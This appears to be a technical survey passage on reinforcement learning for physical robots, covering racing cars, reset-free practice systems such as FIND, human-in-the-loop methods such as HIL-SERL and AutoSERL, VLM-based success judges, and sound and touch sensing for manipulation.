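On the real car, SAC first learned to brake before the walls. Later it hardly moved, or rolled back and forth on the spot. The HoneyBadger had failed in a similar way when it learned to stand still. TD-MPC2 learned to drive steadily around the track. After training, it no longer touched the walls, while MPPI still hit them occasionally. The study measured total reward per attempt instead of lap times or success rates, so its results are hard to compare with those of other racing cars.

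Residual learning helped in simulation but helped little on the real car and sometimes made its driving worse. MPPI's formula assumes that the tyres don't slip, so it drove worse on the real floor than in the simulator. A residual policy that stays close to a controller that drives poorly is unlikely to find a very different way to drive.

Honda and Hosogaya suggest that sensor noise and delays hurt SAC's performance, and that a learned world model may handle them better. They also think that TD-MPC2's model sometimes predicted unrealistically good outcomes, which led the car to try more things. They didn't test either explanation. All three algorithms ran with their default settings, so tuning might have improved SAC's performance.

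### An earlier car that learned from a camera

*FastRLAP* (Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that a real car can learn to race without a world model. Its car was the same size but steered from camera images. A person drove one slow lap of each course, and the car then practised on its own for less than 40 minutes, reversing a short way at a random steering angle whenever it crashed or got stuck. On a small indoor course with two hairpin bends, it cut its lap time from 17 seconds to 10.9. A person driving with a similar camera view took 11.1 seconds, and an expert driving while watching the car from outside took about 7. The car hit something 126 times during that run, but typically not at all in the last five laps.

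FastRLAP's policy could not command a speed below 0.5 m/s, and the car lost reward when it got stuck. This may partly explain why it didn't learn to stand still, as SAC did on the slippery track, though it also had the slow lap to learn from.

### Collisions as a training signal

A collision teaches the robot something only if its sensors detect it. FastRLAP registers a collision when the car's sideways acceleration passes a threshold, and counts the car as stuck if it has moved less than half a metre in three seconds. Its reward is

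$$r = v_{\text{goal}} - 10\,s - 0.2\,|a|\,c$$

where $v_{\text{goal}}$ is the car's speed towards the next checkpoint, $a$ is the sideways acceleration, and $s$ and $c$ are 1 when the car is stuck or has collided and 0 otherwise. Driving straight at a checkpoint at 3.5 m/s earns 3.5 per step. A knock of 20 m/s² costs 4, slightly more than one such step earns, and getting stuck costs 10. So the car can afford to brush a wall if that saves enough time.

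The penalty arrives on impact, when it is too late to brake, but the critic also lowers its estimates for the decisions that led to the crash. Suppose the penalty for a collision is 10 and the collision ends the attempt. If the current policy always crashes ten steps after a certain point, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the crash lowers the critic's estimate at that point by about 9, and steering away has a higher estimated value than continuing.

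In most simulated training for navigation, every collision ends the attempt and moves the robot to a new random scene. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, argue that this deprives the robot of practice in the places where it has difficulty. They let it continue in the same scene until it had collided a set number of times. Each collision still subtracted 10 points from the reward, and the critic still treated it as the end of an attempt. They also kept the robot's first successful step away from the obstacle out of the replay buffer, because otherwise the critic would learn to expect rewards after a crash, even though any crash in a test counts as failure.

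Allowing two collisions per scene worked best overall. Across ten simulated runs, the robot reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% in at least 36.7% fewer steps than under the usual rule. By the end of training the gap was smaller, with success rates of 96% against 93% in the training environment and 80% against 74% in an unfamiliar one. Allowing 50 collisions was worse than resetting after every collision, probably because a robot jammed against an obstacle fills its buffer with almost identical failures.

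All of this learning happened in simulation. Wang and colleagues then ran the policies on two wheeled robots and a four-legged one, in four cluttered settings. The policies trained with two collisions per scene reached their goals, while those trained with immediate resets got stuck or hit something. These were demonstrations without success rates, and they can't show whether the rule would help a physical robot while it is learning.

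After a collision, Wang and colleagues' simulated robot had to free itself using its own half-trained policy. When Stachowicz and colleagues removed automatic reversing from FastRLAP in simulation, the first lap took 405 seconds instead of about 174. Both racing cars handed control to a simple recovery routine, which frees a stuck robot but keeps it in the difficult place.

### Taking corners and finding a route

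These experiments have got much further with local skills, such as taking a corner or dodging a chair, than with finding a route through a building. For the local skills, a robot needs only what it can sense nearby, but to find a route it also needs some knowledge of places out of sight.

Honda and Hosogaya's car learned to take corners without any human driving data, but its track was circular, so it didn't have to find a route. Wang and colleagues' robots also learned to avoid obstacles without human data, but they were always given the distance and direction of the goal. The real wheeled robots got these from a map, which the policy didn't use to plan a path, and the legged robot got them from a radio beacon at the destination.

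FastRLAP did learn to choose between paths over somewhat longer distances. A person drove a slow lap of each course to set three or four checkpoints, which were up to 40 metres apart and often out of sight, and the car found its own way between them. On one outdoor course, it learned to pass a tree on the side with shorter grass, although the other side was more direct.

The car relied on human data in two other ways. Stachowicz and colleagues pretrained its image-processing network on recordings of people driving a different robot, and they mixed data from the slow lap into training. Without that lap's data, the car's best time on the hairpin course was 16.0 seconds, and it collided 206 times. The car also needed satellite positioning or a tracking camera to locate the next checkpoint. Stachowicz and colleagues suggest giving it a picture of the destination instead.

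### Robots that drive and handle objects

A mobile manipulator, a robot with one or more arms on a moving base, has to learn where to stop as well as how to use its arms. In *Fully Autonomous Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Mobile Manipulation*, Sun, Orbik and colleagues (2021) describe one that learned to pick up objects scattered around a room. Their system, ReLMM, used only the robot's own sensors, with no map or demonstrations.

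ReLMM has separate policies for driving and grasping. Six networks predict from the camera image whether each possible grasp would succeed. The robot is more likely to try a grasp if they predict success. It is also more likely to try one if their predictions differ, because it can learn more from the result. After each grasp, the robot holds its gripper up to the camera to check whether it is holding anything. A successful grasp also rewards the driving policy, which therefore learns to stop where the arm can reach an object. The robot then puts the object back in a random place and carries on.

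After briefly practicing grasping with its base stationary, the robot took about 40 to 60 hours to learn the whole task. Without human data, its driving policy learned to search a room, which is more than avoiding obstacles but far less than finding a route through a building.

In *Continuously Improving Mobile Manipulation with Autonomous Real-World RL*, Mendonca, Panov and colleagues (2024) had four-legged Spot robots practise four tasks, including moving chairs and sweeping. The researchers built in basic knowledge of each task, which helped the robots reach an average success rate of 80%.

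### Fewer actions to choose from

Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025), in *SLAC*, cut the learning time on the real robot to 50 minutes by first giving it a smaller set of actions. Their two-armed robot, a Tiago, receives a command of 17 numbers ten times a second: three for the base, two for the head and six for each arm. Even with only three options per number, there would be $3^{17}$, or about 129 million, possible commands at every step. Random commands mostly make the robot twitch, and some drive an arm into the table.

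SLAC replaces these commands with $4^5 = 1{,}024$ compact actions, each lasting five seconds. The 50 minutes of practice contain 30,000 ordinary commands but only 600 choices of compact action. Each choice has a visible effect, such as moving the base to another position, so the robot learns much sooner which choices lead to reward.

A network called the decoder turns each compact action into ordinary commands. It learns in a rough simulator that contains a table or a whiteboard but no task. The researchers list features that the robot can influence, such as the position of its base and the direction of its camera. Each part of a compact action should control one feature and leave the rest alone. Training therefore maximises

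$$J = \sum_i \left[ I(S^i; Z^i) - \lambda\, I(S^{\neg i}; Z^i) \right]$$

$Z^i$ is one part of the compact action, $S^i$ is the feature it should control and $S^{\neg i}$ is all the other features. $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. If $Z^i$ controls the base, an observer should be able to guess $Z^i$ from where the robot ends up, but not from where the camera points. The weight $\lambda$ is small, about 0.1, because some features can't change independently.

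The decoder also loses reward for large or abrupt movements, collisions and excessive force. As a result, even a randomly chosen compact action usually produces a fairly safe movement, which matters most at the start of learning on the real robot.

There, a new policy learns to choose compact actions based on camera images. The reward has several parts, including ones for looking at a mark on the whiteboard, moving towards it and wiping it off. SLAC trains a separate critic for each part and gives it only the relevant parts of the action, so the critic for camera direction doesn't have to learn that the arms are irrelevant.

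Hu and colleagues tested each final policy ten times per task. The table also gives the number of safety violations during training on the real robot:

| Task | SLAC | SERL, real robot only | Simulation only | Simulation, then real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a whiteboard | 9/10, 1 violation | 0/10, 8 violations | 2/10 | 4/10, 34 violations |
| Wipe it with an obstacle in the way | 8/10, 4 violations | 0/10, 22 violations | 2/10 | 2/10, 37 violations |
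| Push rubbish into a tray | 9/10, no violations | 0/10, 6 violations | 4/10 | 3/10, 26 violations |
| Sweep rubbish into a bag it is holding | 7/10, no violations | 0/10, 9 violations | 0/10 | 0/10, 33 violations |

SERL, which learned circuit-board insertion in 20 minutes from 20 demonstrations, had no demonstrations here and had to control a far more complicated robot. Its scores of zero show how hard these tasks are to learn from scratch, but they are little evidence of how well SERL would do with demonstrations.

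SLAC used no demonstrations either. People still chose the features, wrote the rewards and built the two simulated scenes, which took less than 20 minutes each. Hu and colleagues leave automatic resets to future work. The compact actions also limit what the robot can learn. The decoder stays fixed on the real robot, so the robot cannot learn a task that needs finer movements than the decoder can produce.

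In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) kept the full range of commands on a similar Tiago robot but relied on more human help. They started with a policy copied from demonstrations, then trained a residual policy for 25 to 40 minutes, with human corrections making up less than 20% of the data. The success rate rose from 50% to 95% for placing an object and from 45% to 90% for sweeping litter.

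The structure of the actions mattered here too. When one network corrected the base and arm together, placing reached only 60% and sweeping fell to 40%. When each had its own network and the arm's correction took the base's into account, both tasks reached 85%, even before the researchers added their method of learning from human corrections. The arm's correction has to account for the base's movement because a small error in where the base stops becomes a large error at the hand. Picking an object up and then placing it remained difficult, with success rising only from 22.5% to 40% after 40 minutes.

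## A robot arm that chooses what to practise

A robot that practises with objects leaves them in a different place after every attempt. Once it has put a cube in a bowl, it can't practise that again until somebody takes the cube out. If it drops a mug, the mug may end up on its side, where it is harder to grasp. The usual solution is to reset the objects before each new attempt.

FIND, a system that Fang and colleagues published in September 2026, mostly works without resets. After each attempt, it checks where the objects are, works out which tasks are possible from there and tends to pick one that the robot has been doing badly. With this method, a real robot arm raised its average success rate on eight tasks from 55% to 71.9%.

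### Earlier ways to avoid resets

One way to avoid manual resets is to teach the robot to do the resets itself. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy returns everything to the starting state.

The reset policy's critic also acts as a safety check. Before the forward policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, the program checks that

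$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}$$

If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 for a failed one, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is roughly the probability that the robot can still get back to the start. With $Q_{\min} = 0.4$, the program blocks any action that would leave less than a 40% chance of getting back, and the reset policy takes over. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. A person steps in only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times in a row.

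In one test, the reset was the skill the researchers wanted. The forward policy pulled a peg out of a hole, and the reset policy put it back. At first, the safety check stopped the forward policy when the peg had barely left the hole, so the reset policy began with easy insertions and moved on to harder ones as it improved. A policy that always started with the peg outside the hole never learned to insert it.

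All these experiments ran in simulation. The critic can detect a dangerous situation only after the robot has been in a similar one, so the method can't prevent the first accidents. It also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although Eysenbach and colleagues point out that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, replaced the single reset policy with several tasks, each of which put the object in position for another. A real four-fingered hand on a robot arm had to move an object to the middle of the table, pick it up, flip it into its palm and turn it to a certain angle. Each task had its own policy and critic, and the researchers drew up a chart that determined which one to practise next. If the hand dropped the object while turning it, the robot went back to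 the first task, where it spent most of its time early in training.

The hand practised for about 60 hours without human intervention, and by the end it turned the object correctly about 70% of the time. In a second experiment, it learned in about 25 hours to insert a pipe into a fitting on the wall, and succeeded just over 60% of the time. It learned without demonstrations, but people had written the chart and a reward for each task, and the object-turning experiment relied on a motion-capture system to track the object.

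### FIND's practice loop

Fang and colleagues argue that a robot able to restore any scene would already have most of the skills it is supposed to learn. For example, standing a fallen mug upright can be harder than hanging it up. FIND therefore doesn't restore scenes.

Its robot arm has a two-finger gripper, one camera on its wrist and another pointed at the table. The table holds two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a stand for hanging mugs. The eight tasks form four pairs, and the tasks in each pair undo each other: putting a cube in the bowl and taking it out, stacking and unstacking the cubes, opening and closing the drawer, and hanging up the mug and taking it down. People recorded 50 demonstrations of each task, 400 in total. The researchers used these demonstrations to adapt a VLA called π0.5 to this table and as the first data for reinforcement learning.

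Each round of practice has four steps:

1. **List the possible tasks.** A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, examines a photo of the table. If the cube is in the bowl, the robot can take it out but can't put it in. The researchers wrote the list of tasks and the rules for when each is possible, so the VLM can't invent new ones.
2. **Choose one.** The program picks at random among the possible tasks but favours those with a low recent success rate.
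3. **Attempt it.** The VLA controls the arm, and a residual policy may correct its actions.
4. **Judge the result.** The VLM compares photos from before and after the attempt and decides whether it succeeded. A single photo of an open drawer wouldn't show whether the robot had opened it.

The VLM's verdict serves as the reward and also goes into a record of the last 20 attempts at that task. The share of successes in this record, $\hat p_i$, determines the weight of task $i$ in the next choice:

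$$w_i = \max(\epsilon,\, 1-\hat p_i), \qquad P(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j\ \text{possible}} w_j}$$

Suppose two tasks are possible, with recent success rates of 0.9 and 0.4. Their weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so the program picks them 14% and 86% of the time. If the weaker task improves to 0.8, its weight falls to 0.2 and its share to 67%. A third task with a success rate of 0.2 would have the largest weight, but the program can't pick it until the objects are in the right places. Because of the minimum weight $\epsilon$, the robot still occasionally tries tasks it has mastered, so any decline shows up.

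This rule favours tasks that the robot fails at, whether or not practice helps. A task that is too hard for the robot would keep taking up a large share of its attempts. *Deliberate Practice* (2026) proposes allocating a fixed number of attempts according to how much each skill is likely to improve. It estimates the rate of improvement $\Delta$ from changes in the success rate $p$:

$$\Delta^t = \epsilon\,\Delta^{t-1} + (1-\epsilon)\,(p^t - p^{t-1})$$

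Here $\epsilon$ is a smoothing factor between 0 and 1. If $\epsilon = 0.8$ and a skill that had been improving by 5 percentage points per round stops improving, its estimated rate of improvement falls to 4 points after one round and about 1.6 after five. FIND would keep favouring this skill for as long as its success rate stayed low.

### When the residual policy may act

The program scales down the residual policy's correction $\Delta a$ by a factor $\alpha$ and adds it to the VLA's action:

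$$a_{\text{new}} = a_{\text{VLA}} + \alpha\,\Delta a$$

The robot uses the corrected action only if the critic expects it to be better by more than a threshold $\delta$:

$$Q(s, a_{\text{new}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{VLA}}) > \delta$$

For example, suppose $\delta$ is 0.05 and the critic values the VLA's action at 0.50. The robot makes a correction valued at 0.60 but not one valued at 0.53. The program averages ten critic estimates so that a chance overestimate is less likely to pass the test. The residual policy proposes no corrections at first, so the robot starts with the VLA's skill.

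### What six hours of practice achieved

Fang and colleagues repeated the training five times. At the end of each run, people judged 20 attempts at every task, or 800 attempts in all. The average success rate of 71.9% means the failure rate fell from 45% to 28%.

In one typical run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours, and a person stepped in 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven it couldn't separate objects, and in two an object was out of reach. Someone therefore had to stay nearby during practice, although they didn't have to label successes. The researchers mention no damage to the arm.

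Two further sets of runs, each leaving out one part of the system, suggest that both parts matter. The robot improved much more slowly when the program stopped favouring weak tasks, and much less when the residual policy could act without the critic's approval. The study doesn't compare FIND with the obvious alternative of spending the same six hours recording more demonstrations.

FIND also depends on using tasks that come in reversible pairs, so that each success sets up another task. A robot that cuts vegetables or glues parts together can't undo its work, so it would need a supply of new vegetables or parts. The VLA must already succeed some of the time, because the residual policy makes only small corrections. Most of the interventions happened when objects landed in positions that the demonstrations had hardly covered, such as a mug lying at an unusual angle. In *CoachSI* (2026), a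 VLM helps more directly by supplying the next step when a policy stalls, and the policy then trains on the attempts that succeeded.

### How reliable is the automatic judge?

The VLM that FIND uses, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged all 100 test pairs of photos correctly and chose possible tasks correctly in 96 of 100 scenes. Four other models got 95 to 98 of the pairs right. A perfect score on 100 pairs doesn't rule out occasional errors, since a model that is wrong 3% of the time would still get all 100 right in about one of every 20 such tests.

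Other tests of VLMs as judges have had much worse results. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 VLM-based judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 collections. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge gets right, so guessing scores 0.5. The best judge scored 0.77. The judges did very well when the outcome was visible in how an object had moved, but scored no better than about 0.6 on assembly tasks that depend on contact. FIND's tasks are of the easy kind, since it is plain to see whether a cube is in a bowl. In an assembly task, a plug that is almost in its socket looks much like one that is fully in.

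VLMs can mistake success for failure and failure for success. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer, but 5 out of 5 to one that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 recognised 90% of failures in real robot videos but only 66% of successes.

Such errors do more harm when the policy rarely succeeds. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, a judge with GPT-5's error rates approves about 7 of the 10 successes and 9 of the 90 failures, so more than half of the rewards go to failures. If the policy succeeds 55 times, as FIND's did at the start, the judge approves about 36 successes and 4 or 5 failures, so only about one reward in nine goes to a failure. A policy may also learn to exploit a judge's consistent mistakes.

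Developers can make a judge stricter or train it for the job. *VLAW* (2026) found that a VLM's plain yes-or-no answers labelled too many failed attempts as successes. It therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 80%, which greatly reduced the number of false successes. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained an open model on about 52,600 recordings and reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new attempts, all by one type of arm. Running the model costs about $0.19 in computing time per 1,000 verdicts. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) instead uses a VLM without further training, because specialised judges usually need large robot datasets.

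### What each attempt costs

FIND chooses tasks by success rate alone, ignoring the time, wear and human help that each attempt involves. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma recorded how long each attempt by their low-cost arm took, how far the joints moved (a rough measure of wear) and whether a person had to help. In a first ten-minute session, failed attempts took up 56% of the time that the policies were running. Towards the end, the arm twice hovered one or two centimetres above the cube until the 48-second limit ran out, and its rule for choosing tasks would have made it try again indefinitely.

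They propose choosing the action with the best balance of benefit and cost. Over a series of attempts, the robot should maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_n \left(G_n - \lambda_t t_n - \lambda_d d_n - \lambda_h h_n\right)\right]$$

where $G_n$ is the improvement in skill from attempt $n$, $t_n$ is its duration, $d_n$ is the joint movement and $h_n$ is the number of times a person helped. The weights $\lambda$ express how much the owner cares about each cost. If the policies don't learn, as in this experiment, $G_n$ is simply 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

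They haven't yet run this method on the robot. So far they have compared only the two simpler rules from their 51-minute test:

| Cost | Keep trying | Ask for help after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 3 (31 min) | 2 (20 min) |
| Share of policy running time lost to failures | 27% | 36% |
| Robot time per success | 50 s | 57 s |
| Joint movement per success | 7,690° | 8,326° |
| Human time per success | 2.3 s | 10.4 s |

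Asking for help looks worse on every measure, but five sessions are too few to show a real difference. If the two rules were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 21% of the time for success rates and about 40% of the time for time lost to failures. Most of the extra human time came from cubes the arm had knocked out of reach, which can happen under either rule. The stops after two failures accounted for only 0.8 of the 10.4 seconds.

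The result gives a reason to doubt that a retry limit saves time. A limit makes sense if one failure makes another more likely, but right after failing to place the cube, the arm succeeded 8 times out of 13 (62%), about the same as its overall rate of 28 out of 47 (60%). Thirteen cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect of one failure on the next attempt.

Telrandhe and Sharma also applied a rule to the recorded data that weighed the time a person spends helping against the robot time saved. Each success took about 50 seconds of robot time, and a requested reset took a person about 9 seconds. If both kinds of time count equally, asking for help is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by at least about 17 percentage points. In all ten cases where the robot could have asked for help, the estimate based on earlier attempts was no gain, so under this rule it would never have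 asked.

The robot spent about a quarter of its time returning to its starting position and checking the result, whichever rule it followed. FIND has a similar overhead. It asks the VLM two questions per attempt, which together take about 7 seconds, or 51 minutes over 456 attempts. A fleet of robots that pools its experience can fit more attempts into each hour, but each attempt still takes robot time.

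### Higher success with a person correcting the robot

FIND's success rate of 72% would be too low for most factories. Systems that learn one task at a time have reached 100%, usually with a person watching. The best known is HIL-SERL. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of it on tasks such as inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt.

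A person first records 20 to 30 demonstrations and about 1,200 labelled examples of success and failure. The labelled examples are used to train a classifier that provides the reward. While the robot practises, the person watches and takes control with a 3D mouse whenever it gets stuck. The program stores these corrections with the demonstrations and draws half of every training batch from this combined set, so it often trains the critic and policy on them. The person steps in less and less as the robot improves.

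After training, the robot succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each of 12 tasks. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours to learn, and the timing belt task took 6. Imitation learning, mostly with a similar amount of human help, succeeded in an average of 49.7% of attempts and took almost twice as long per attempt. The robot assembled parts of a computer without damaging them, and the computer started up afterwards.

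The corrections were essential for the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot succeeded in 48% of attempts at the memory card task and 0% at a car dashboard task that needed two arms. It still flipped an object in a pan every time. Without demonstrations or corrections, it never succeeded at any of the three.

Luo and colleagues also tried a residual policy on top of an imitation policy, the approach that FIND uses. It succeeded in 97% of trials at flipping but 0% at the two assembly tasks. They think the imitation policy was too imprecise to build on. This is a reason to doubt that FIND would work on such tasks without a better VLA.

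### Practice without any reward

In *Learnings from deploying Human in the Loop Reinforcement Learning (HIL-SERL) on SO-101*, Kim, Saha and colleagues describe how a team of hobbyists tried to train a cheap arm to pick up a cube using this method. In simulation, the robot almost never earned a reward unless a person took over and guided it to the cube.

When every attempt earns a reward of 0, the critic learns that all actions are worth 0, which gives the policy no basis for choosing between them. If random movement picked up the cube once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt took 30 seconds, the first reward would take about eight hours on average. A correction that ends in success gives the critic a reward to learn from straight away.

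The team's first two or three hours of training on the real arm achieved nothing, at least partly because of a software bug that affected training after each interruption. A policy trained for 16 hours in simulation also failed on the real arm, and after four more hours of training there it made only some successful picks. Confining the arm to a small space around the cube helped most. With this limit and a person's corrections, the arm learned a working policy from scratch in about 40 minutes. Kim and colleagues estimate that two hours of recording demonstrations would have given a similar result, though they found corrections less tiring. They still had to put the cube back by hand.

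### One demonstration instead of a supervisor

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replace the person's corrections with a single recorded movement. Their system, AutoSERL, compares the position of the robot's hand with a section of the recorded path that advances during the attempt. If the hand is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in that section, AutoSERL steers it back, unless that would move it backwards along the path.

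A second rule applies when the robot gets stuck against the target, for example when a plug catches on the edge of a socket. If the hand makes almost no progress for 20 steps, the program moves it back to a safe point and replays the recording up to the point of contact. Without this rule, the robot did worse than with no automatic corrections, because the first rule could steer it into places where it got stuck.

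The program stops correcting the robot once the robot succeeds in an attempt with fewer than ten corrections. When the researchers left the corrections on while the robot learned to open a drawer, its success rate peaked and then declined, perhaps partly because the policy came to rely on them. With the corrections off, the robot can also find a better path than the one it was shown. In the plug task, the demonstration took 99 steps and the trained policy took 54.

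AutoSERL succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts at each of six tasks, after 8 to 45 minutes of training. In the same tests, HIL-SERL needed 6 to 70 minutes and was faster on only one task. But each attempt in this comparison started from the same position, and a person still labelled every success. AutoSERL also suits only tasks in which the robot brings one object to one target.

### Correcting a large model in the last millimetre

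RL Token, like FIND, starts from a VLA, but it practises only the hardest part of a task. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) used it to drive a tiny screw, fasten a zip tie, and plug in a charger and an Ethernet cable.

The VLA represents each scene with too many numbers for a small network to learn from quickly. An added network therefore compresses them into one short list, the "RL token". It learns to keep enough information in the token for another network to reconstruct the original numbers. The VLA then stays fixed, and a small policy and critic learn from the token.

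The VLA proposes the next ten actions, $\tilde a$, which cover 0.2 seconds, and the small policy produces its own version, $a$. Training minimises

$$-Q(x,a) + \beta\,\|a-\tilde a\|^2$$

where $x$ is the token together with readings from the robot's joints. The second term penalises changes to the VLA's proposal, so a large change is worthwhile only if the critic expects a large gain. FIND either makes a correction or ignores it, while RL Token can adjust the size of each one.

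Choosing ten actions at a time also helps the critic. The difficult part of a task lasts 5 to 20 seconds, or 250 to 1,000 actions, and the only reward comes at the end. Grouping the actions in tens reduces this to 25 to 100 decisions, so the reward affects the critic's estimates for the early decisions after fewer updates. HIL-SERL, which chooses single actions, failed to learn the Ethernet task in this setup. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the robot acting 50 times a second instead of 10 and to the lack of limits on its working space, which were the kind of limits the hobbyists had needed.

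Success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. On the Ethernet task, the VLA was already reliable, but training made the robot faster. Its typical attempt went from 4.6 seconds to 1.3, compared with 2.9 for a human operator. It had learned to press the plug against the port and wiggle it, which nobody had demonstrated. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that this took two hours, of which 15 minutes were robot data and the rest went to resets and other overhead.

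### How much help each system needs

| System | Before practice | During practice | Robot time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually resetting tasks, robot hand | no demonstrations; rewards and task chart | none | 60 h and 25 h | about 70% and 60% |
| FIND | 50 demonstrations per task; task list | 30 rescues in one run | 6 h for eight tasks | 55% → 71.9% |
| HIL-SERL | 20–30 demonstrations per task; about 1,200 labelled examples | corrections, some resets | mostly 1–2.5 h per task | 100% |
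| AutoSERL | 1 demonstration per task | success labels | 8–45 min per task | 100% |
| RL Token | 1–10 h of demonstrations per task | success labels, handover from the VLA, optional corrections | 15 min–5 h per task | 20% → 65% on the hardest task |

The success rates come from different tasks and conditions. AutoSERL's attempts all began in the same position, while FIND's objects lay wherever the last attempt had left them. Some of the gap between FIND and the systems that reach 100% may therefore come from its harder starting positions.

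FIND needed more demonstrations per task than HIL-SERL, so it saves human help only during practice. It saves more help the longer practice lasts, because a person using HIL-SERL has to watch the robot closely while it learns each new task.

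## Learning to handle objects by sound and touch

The robot arms described so far relied mainly on cameras and joint sensors. But when a gripper closes on an object, its fingers hide the points of contact. An image can't directly show how hard the fingers are pressing, whether the object has begun to slip or how full an opaque bottle is. Microphones and touch sensors can supply some of this information. Many robots use it to copy human demonstrations more reliably, and a few use it to learn by trial and error on their own hardware.

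### What a camera misses

In *Tactile Beyond Pixels* (Higuera, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a robot hand had to push a plug into a socket using a camera on its wrist. From that angle, the prongs often appeared to be right above the openings when they weren't, so the robot pressed down in the wrong place.

Other tasks depend on properties that images don't show. *TAP-VLA* (2026) describes two, one that depends on the weight of a medicine bottle and one that depends on an object's centre of mass. A policy that used only cameras did no better than guessing, and neither did two that also received touch data. A fourth policy, which received the touch readings as marks on the camera image, succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts at the first task and 25 of 30 at the second. Touch readings evidently help little unless the network receives them in a suitable form.

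### Three ways to sense contact

**Contact microphones** contain a piezoelectric element, which produces a voltage when a vibration bends it. For *VibeAct*, Mao, Yoo and colleagues (2026) put two of them inside each fingertip of a robot hand. The microphones also pick up unwanted vibrations from the robot's motors.

**Active acoustic sensing** adds an emitter that sends a vibration through the finger and the object to a receiver. The recorded vibration depends on the object and on how the fingers hold it. Because the robot makes the sound itself, this can work even during a silent, motionless grip. In *MicCheck*, Oh, Inui and colleagues (2025) mention an earlier robot that relied only on an emitter and a receiver for guidance while inserting a peg. They also point out that the extra parts complicate the hardware.

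**Gel sensors** film a soft pad as it deforms, showing where and how deeply an object is pressing. Many gels also have printed dots that shift when something pulls the surface sideways. The Digit 360, the dome-shaped fingertip that Higuera and colleagues used, combines an internal camera with two contact microphones, an accelerometer and a pressure sensor. The camera takes 30 images a second, while the microphones take 48,000 readings. A 5-millisecond click can fall between two images, but it spans 240 microphone readings.

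### From a vibration to a movement

MicCheck uses a cheap clip-on microphone as a contact sensor. The microphone sits in the gripper, with its foam cover against the object. Its signal becomes a movement in four steps:

1. **Cut out a slice.** Every 0.04 seconds, the program takes the last 0.2 seconds of sound, which consists of 9,600 readings.
2. **Make a spectrogram.** It divides the slice into short overlapping pieces and calculates how much energy each piece has at each frequency. The result is a grid, with time along one side and frequency along the other.
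3. **Emphasise impacts.** It doubles the values above about 7,200 Hz to bring out sharp knocks.
4. **Choose the movement.** A neural network combines the grid with a camera image and the current joint angles, and outputs the next 100 target positions for the joints.

The grid has 32 frequency bands, which are narrow at the low end and wide at the high end, roughly as in human hearing. They are evenly spaced on the mel scale, which is commonly defined as

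$$m = 2595\,\log_{10}\!\left(1+\frac{f}{700}\right)$$

where $f$ is the frequency in hertz. If the bands run from 0 to 24,000 Hz, the lowest is about 80 Hz wide and the highest about 2,600 Hz.

Shorter pieces in step 2 show more precisely when a knock happened but less precisely which frequencies it contained, because a piece that lasts $T$ seconds can separate frequencies only if they are at least about $1/T$ apart. In *Audio-VLA*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shortened the pieces to 1,024 readings to catch brief contacts. At 44,100 readings a second, each piece lasts 23 milliseconds and can separate frequencies that are at least about 43 Hz apart.

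### Copying people, with sound added

MicCheck's policy learned by imitation. People steered a low-cost arm through each task 20 times, while the computer recorded images, joint angles and sound.

The main test was a picking and pouring task with a soft plastic bottle cap and a metal screw. The policy succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts with sound and 4 of 10 without. Without sound, the robot often held the cap insecurely and dropped it. The comparison is fair, because both versions learned from the same demonstrations with the sound removed for one, but it is small. If sound made no difference, a gap this large would still occur about 17% of the time.

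The robot also unplugged a tight connector in all 10 attempts. It did worse at shaking the cap and sorting it by whether it contained a screw, succeeding in 13 of 20 attempts. It sorted notepads by texture correctly in 11 of 20. The robot abandoned some of the failed attempts, and in others background or motor noise caused it to make the wrong decision.

Wei and colleagues describe two earlier projects, both from 2024, in which robots learned from contact sound recorded with piezoelectric microphones. *Hearing Touch* first trained its network on recordings with both sound and images, so that the network had less to learn from robot data. *ManiWAV* built a hand-held device with a microphone, which let people record demonstrations without a robot.

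Wei and colleagues went on to add sound to a VLA. They took a network pretrained on general audio, trained it further on ManiWAV's recordings and connected it to a large language model that also received images and a written instruction. The combined model then learned from 40 demonstrations of each task on a real arm with a contact microphone on either side of the gripper:

| Task on the real robot | Success without sound | Success with sound | Average progress without → with sound |
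|---|---|---|---|
| Erase a 10 cm line from a whiteboard | 20% | 60% | 46% → 73% |
| Scoop 5 g of oatmeal | 10% | 30% | 35% → 72% |

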